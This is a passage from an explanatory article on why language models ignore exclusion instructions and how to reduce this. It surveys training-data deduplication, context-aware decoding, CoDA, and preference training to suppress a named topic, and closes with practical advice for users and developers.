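The researchers applied both methods to C4, a large web corpus whose creators had already removed some duplicates. It still contained one 61-word sentence about wedding designs more than 60,000 times. Real training data therefore does contain the overwhelming repetition of a single sentence that the red-fruit example assumes.

"Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better" reports on models with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on either a original corpus or one of two deduplicated versions of it. Each model wrote 100,000 texts without a prompt. After one pass through the original corpus, 1.926% of the tokens the model wrote were in passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. The share was 10 to 14 times lower for the deduplicated models, at 0.189% when near-identical documents were removed and 0.138% when repeated passages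 were removed. These models predicted unique text about as well as the original model did.

Removing copies reduced recitation, which is good evidence for premise 2. However, the deduplicated models still reproduced a passage more often if it had duplicates in the original corpus than if it was unique. The paper suggests that stricter deduplication may be necessary. Another possibility is that much-copied text is easier to predict, as Carlini and colleagues found with blank space.

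### Short sentences that survive

Neither method would reliably remove the red-fruit sentence. The first method has a minimum of 50 tokens and the sentence has only about ten, so it would keep the sentence unless the text around it was also copied. The second method compares whole documents, so it would miss the sentence if the rest of each page was different.

Wang, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, measured how much repetition remains after developers remove near-identical documents. They split the remaining text of a large educational web corpus by line and by sentence. Lines that occurred more than 20 times made up 11.1% of the text, and sentences that did so made up 16.7%. Most of the highly repeated pieces were page templates, menus, copyright notices and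 advertisements, so a repeated sentence about fruit would not be typical.

Wang and colleagues then designed a method that works on these shorter pieces and varies how many copies it keeps. For a 60-character piece, about the length of the red-fruit sentence, their formula keeps all the copies if there are 5, about 12 if there are 33, and only 1 if there are 200. But the program does not delete stretches shorter than 100 characters, because that would leave documents full of small gaps. A 60-character sentence would therefore stay on every page where the text around it was unique, however many pages contained it.

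### Repetition that developers keep on purpose

Developers of open corpora now often remove copies and then put some of them back. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open family of models, describes a three-stage deduplication process that cut a web corpus from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. The developers wanted a clean base so they could later repeat high-quality documents. They cite earlier findings that the number of copies is a weak sign of quality, and that the benefit of repeating a document falls quickly after a few copies.

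*FineWeb2* (2025), which covers more than 1,000 languages, keeps one document from each group of near-copies and records the group's size. A later step, called rehydration, repeats some documents up to ten times. The developers chose which to repeat by checking how often their quality filters rejected documents from groups of different sizes. In most languages they checked, the filters rejected unique documents and the most heavily copied ones more often than those in between, so the method mainly repeats documents from mid-sized groups. An earlier scheme described in the paper instead repeated documents with over 1,000 duplicates the most.

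Other projects leave more of the choice to whoever trains the model. *LLM360 K2* (2025) stores the number of duplicates with each document so that users can restore the web's natural frequencies. *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) also argues for tracking these frequencies and warns that too much deduplication can lower quality. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, offers optional weights that rise with the number of copies but are capped for very large groups, which are often spam or standard notices.

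Wang and colleagues found some evidence that keeping a few copies of repeated text is better than removing every possible copy. They trained models on differently processed versions of the corpus and averaged their scores on eight tests. Models scored 51.89 without further deduplication, 52.14 when the program kept one copy of each repeated piece, and 52.90 when it used their formula. Removing near-identical documents without shortening repeated pieces lowered the score to 51.51. These differences are small.

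In the red-fruit argument, we therefore can't infer from a developer's deduplication policy how often a particular sentence occurs in the final training data. Deduplication does make a model less likely to be trained on tens of thousands of copies of one document. If a model trained on a deduplicated corpus still lists apples after the user has ruled them out, copies of whole documents are an unlikely cause, but a short sentence repeated across many different pages could still be responsible.

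### Deduplication and obedience

The 2021 experiments measured copying and text prediction. Wang and colleagues tested factual knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, exam questions and programming. Neither study tested whether a model follows an instruction to exclude something, so their results don't show that deduplication fixes duplication bias.

In the missing comparison, researchers would train one model on the original corpus and another on the deduplicated version, then give both the same requests with and without exclusions. If copies cause the failure, the second model should violate fewer exclusions, and most of the improvement should involve items that the removed passages favoured. An equal improvement on every item would instead suggest that cleaner data helps in general.

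Even if a developer removed every copy from the training data, related words would still appear together. A recipe for apple tart and a page about pigments in fruit skin may not share five consecutive words, so a program that looks for copies would not connect them. The developer would have to edit the pages themselves, as Nadkarni and colleagues did when they separated "Paris" from "France". But removing associations this way could make the model less useful. Kang and Choi found that models are less accurate about facts whose words rarely appear together, and a user who asks for red fruits needs a model that knows apples are red. The remedy for premise 4 therefore has to change how the model uses the association, not remove it.

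### Amplifying the effect of a condition

Context-aware decoding leaves the model and its training data alone. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model twice for each new token, once with a condition in the prompt and once without it. The program then combines the two scores for each possible token:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with the condition − α × score without it

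The scores are logits, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. At α = 0, decoding is unchanged. At α = 1, each token's new probability is proportional to the square of its probability with the condition, divided by its probability without it.

Using the invented numbers from the start of this article, suppose that "excluding apples" lowers the probability of apples from 60% to 35% and raises cherries from 20% to 30%. Greedy decoding would still print "apples". With α = 1, apples get a weight of 0.35²/0.60, or about 0.20, and cherries get 0.30²/0.20, or 0.45, so the program prints "cherries". The exclusion had already shifted the probabilities in the right direction, and the adjustment amplified that shift enough to change the answer.

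The method can't help if the condition has no effect on the model, because there is no difference to amplify. If mentioning the item makes it more probable, the method amplifies that increase. For example, suppose a request to exclude loganberries raises their probability from 1% to 10%, while cherries stay at 20%. The weights are 0.10²/0.01 = 1 for loganberries and 0.20²/0.20 = 0.2 for cherries, so the adjustment takes loganberries from half as likely as cherries to five times as likely. Whether context-aware decoding helps with an exclusion is therefore a clue to why the exclusion failed.

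Shi and colleagues tested the method on Memo Trap, the set of familiar sayings with unfamiliar endings. They treated the instruction (for example, to end a quote with "early") as the condition, and the start of the saying ("Better late than") as the rest of the prompt. Meta's LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters produced the required ending for 23.8% of items with ordinary decoding and 57.1% with the method. The 30-billion-parameter version improved from 25.8% to 50.6%. Every other model they tested on Memo Trap also improved.

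The result supports premise 5 for these models. Their probabilities already reflected the instruction to some extent, but their preference for the familiar ending was often stronger. But the formula subtracts any preference the model has without the condition, whatever its source, so its success doesn't show that repetition created the preference. Memo Trap is also a favourable case because its instruction names the word to write, whereas an instruction like "excluding apples" names the word to avoid.

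Instruction tuning made a larger difference than the decoding method, as far as different model families can be compared. FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned model with 11 billion parameters, got 82.0% of the sayings right with ordinary decoding and 88.7% with the adjustment. However, the adjustment lowered the same model's accuracy on ordinary questions with an accurate document in the prompt from 85.5% to 82.5%. It also doubles the computation because the model has to run twice, as *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) points out.

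### Finding the condition automatically

Context-aware decoding requires someone to mark which part of the prompt is the condition. CoDA, the decoding method that Zhang and colleagues proposed alongside their law of knowledge overshadowing, is designed to find that part automatically. It hides one token of the request at a time and checks how the model's predictions change. If hiding "African" in a request for a famous African researcher in machine learning barely changes the predictions, that suggests the model was giving the word too little weight.

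Once it has identified a neglected word, the program scores each plausible next token y by

log p(y | full request) − log p(y | request with the word hidden)

A name scores zero if it is equally likely with and without "African", and above zero if the word makes it more likely. The program considers only tokens at least 1% as likely as the most likely one, to avoid choosing an absurd token whose probability merely rose from almost nothing. It has a separate rule for tokens that become plausible only when "African" is visible.

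The 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 followed the instruction on 28.8% of the sayings with greedy decoding and 41.9% with CoDA. On the group's own questions about the time of events, where common statements outnumber rare ones, CoDA raised its score from 41.4% to 65.0%. Mistral, a model of the same size, gained 11.2 percentage points on the sayings and 21.7 on the time questions.

The program added no facts and did no training, so these gains are evidence that at least some of the neglected knowledge is still in the model. Zhang and colleagues report that the method works less well when the common statements outnumber the rare ones by more, or when the condition is a smaller part of the request. This fits premise 4, because a stronger competing association leaves less of the condition's effect to recover. But contrasting two sets of predictions is far from a complete solution,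 since both models still ended more than half of the sayings wrongly.

### Training a model to avoid a named topic

Another approach trains the model on examples of obeying a ban. In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) told chatbots to avoid one topic, which they call the pink elephant, and discuss a related one instead, for example to avoid American universities and talk about British ones.

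To make training examples, the researchers had GPT-4 generate about 2,500 pairs of competing topics, such as Nike and Adidas. Another model wrote conversations in which a chatbot ended up mentioning the forbidden topic, then criticised the chatbot's last reply and rewrote it without the mention. This produced 162,000 conversations, each with a bad reply and a better one.

The researchers trained OpenHermes, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2, to prefer the rewritten replies. They used direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. The test conversations used pairs of topics that did not appear in training, so a model couldn't succeed by memorising a list of things to avoid. GPT-4 judged whether each new reply mentioned the forbidden topic. On a sample of 200 replies, it agreed with one human judge 94.5% of the time and with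 another 98.5% of the time.

| Model | Mentioned the topic without a ban | Mentioned it despite a ban |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes, 7 billion | 33% | 36% |
| The same after training | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes, 13 billion | 34% | 34% |
| The same after training | 34% | 15% |
| Llama 2 chat, 13 billion | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

Before training, the ban had no benefit for either version of OpenHermes. Training cut forbidden mentions by more than half, to about the level of GPT-4. It had little effect on general ability. Scores on a set of standard tests rose slightly in both versions, while scores on a conversation test rose in the smaller version and fell in the larger one.

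The training changed how the models responded to the ban rather than how inclined they were to mention these topics in general, since the figures without a ban hardly changed. Across the table, models that mention the topic equally often without a ban mention it between 13% and 36% of the time when told not to. Rana found that, within one model, a stronger preference for a word makes a ban more likely to fail. These results show that models with similar average preferences can also differ greatly in how well they suppress them.

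The averages could hide differences between topics, and the study did not count how often each topic occurs in the training data. Still, the improvement is hard to explain if failure depends only on how strongly a model has memorised something. Kim and colleagues' results support the same conclusion, since instruction tuning greatly reduced the use of memorised answers that conflicted with the prompt.

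Castricato and colleagues also tried classifier-free guidance, which, like context-aware decoding, amplifies the difference a prompt makes. It had minimal effect. In the original models, this may be because the ban made almost no difference for the guidance to amplify. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the guidance also did little for the trained models, which the ban did affect.

Unlike this test, a request for red fruits names something to leave out without naming a particular alternative. Castricato and colleagues also left to future work the harder cases of banning a whole category or several items at once, so it is uncertain how far the same training would help with "no apples, cherries or anything that grows on a tree".

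### What a user or developer can do

A user can avoid naming the unwanted item by describing what they do want. "Name some red berries and stone fruits" rules out apples without mentioning them. This should help if mentioning apples makes them more probable. It may also help if "red fruit" is too strongly associated with apples, because the new request has different associations. It would be less useful for testing the cause, since it removes the mention and changes the associations at the same time.

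The evidence for this advice is indirect. In Rana's experiment, the ban raised the forbidden word's probability in about a quarter of failures, and models in another study were worse at producing an exact number of words when the instruction was negative. Neither study compared an exclusion with a positive request for the same items. The rewording can also rule out more than the user intended. For example, pomegranates are red fruits, but a model might not count them as berries.

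Asking the model to check its draft has more direct support. Zhang and colleagues tested a method of this kind, self-reflection, as an alternative to CoDA. It raised the share of correct sayings by 5.9 percentage points in Llama 2 and 5.5 in Mistral, about half the gain from CoDA. Generating several answers and picking the one most consistent with the rest lowered that share by 1.2 points in Llama 2 and raised it by 1.3 in Mistral. This is what one would expect if the model consistently favours the familiar ending rather than occasionally slipping into it, because most of the answers would then contain the same mistake.

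The contents of the prompt may affect how well a model checks a draft. When Castricato and colleagues had a model rewrite bad replies, it often failed to remove the forbidden topic if the original plan for the conversation was still in the prompt, so they took the plan out before asking for a revision. A developer could give the checking step only the request and the draft, though the researchers did not test this as a way to correct a chatbot's answers to users. Checking also helps only if the model then corrects the draft, and Wu and colleagues found that models often pointed out a problem but carried on regardless.

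Finally, a program outside the model can search each answer for the forbidden item and request another answer if the item appears. Suppose a five-item list has a 23% chance of including apples, as in the sampling example at the start. If attempts are independent, the chance that two lists in a row include apples is about 5%, and the chance for three is about 1%. With greedy decoding, repeating the same request would normally produce the same list, so the program would have to change the request or the decoding method.

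Castricato and colleagues used filters based on spelling and similarity of meaning to clean their training examples, but did not test them on live answers. A spelling filter for "apples" would miss "Red Delicious", while a filter based on meaning could catch it but might also reject pears. Filtering can remove an unwanted item whatever made the model choose it, so its success would not show whether repetition was the cause.
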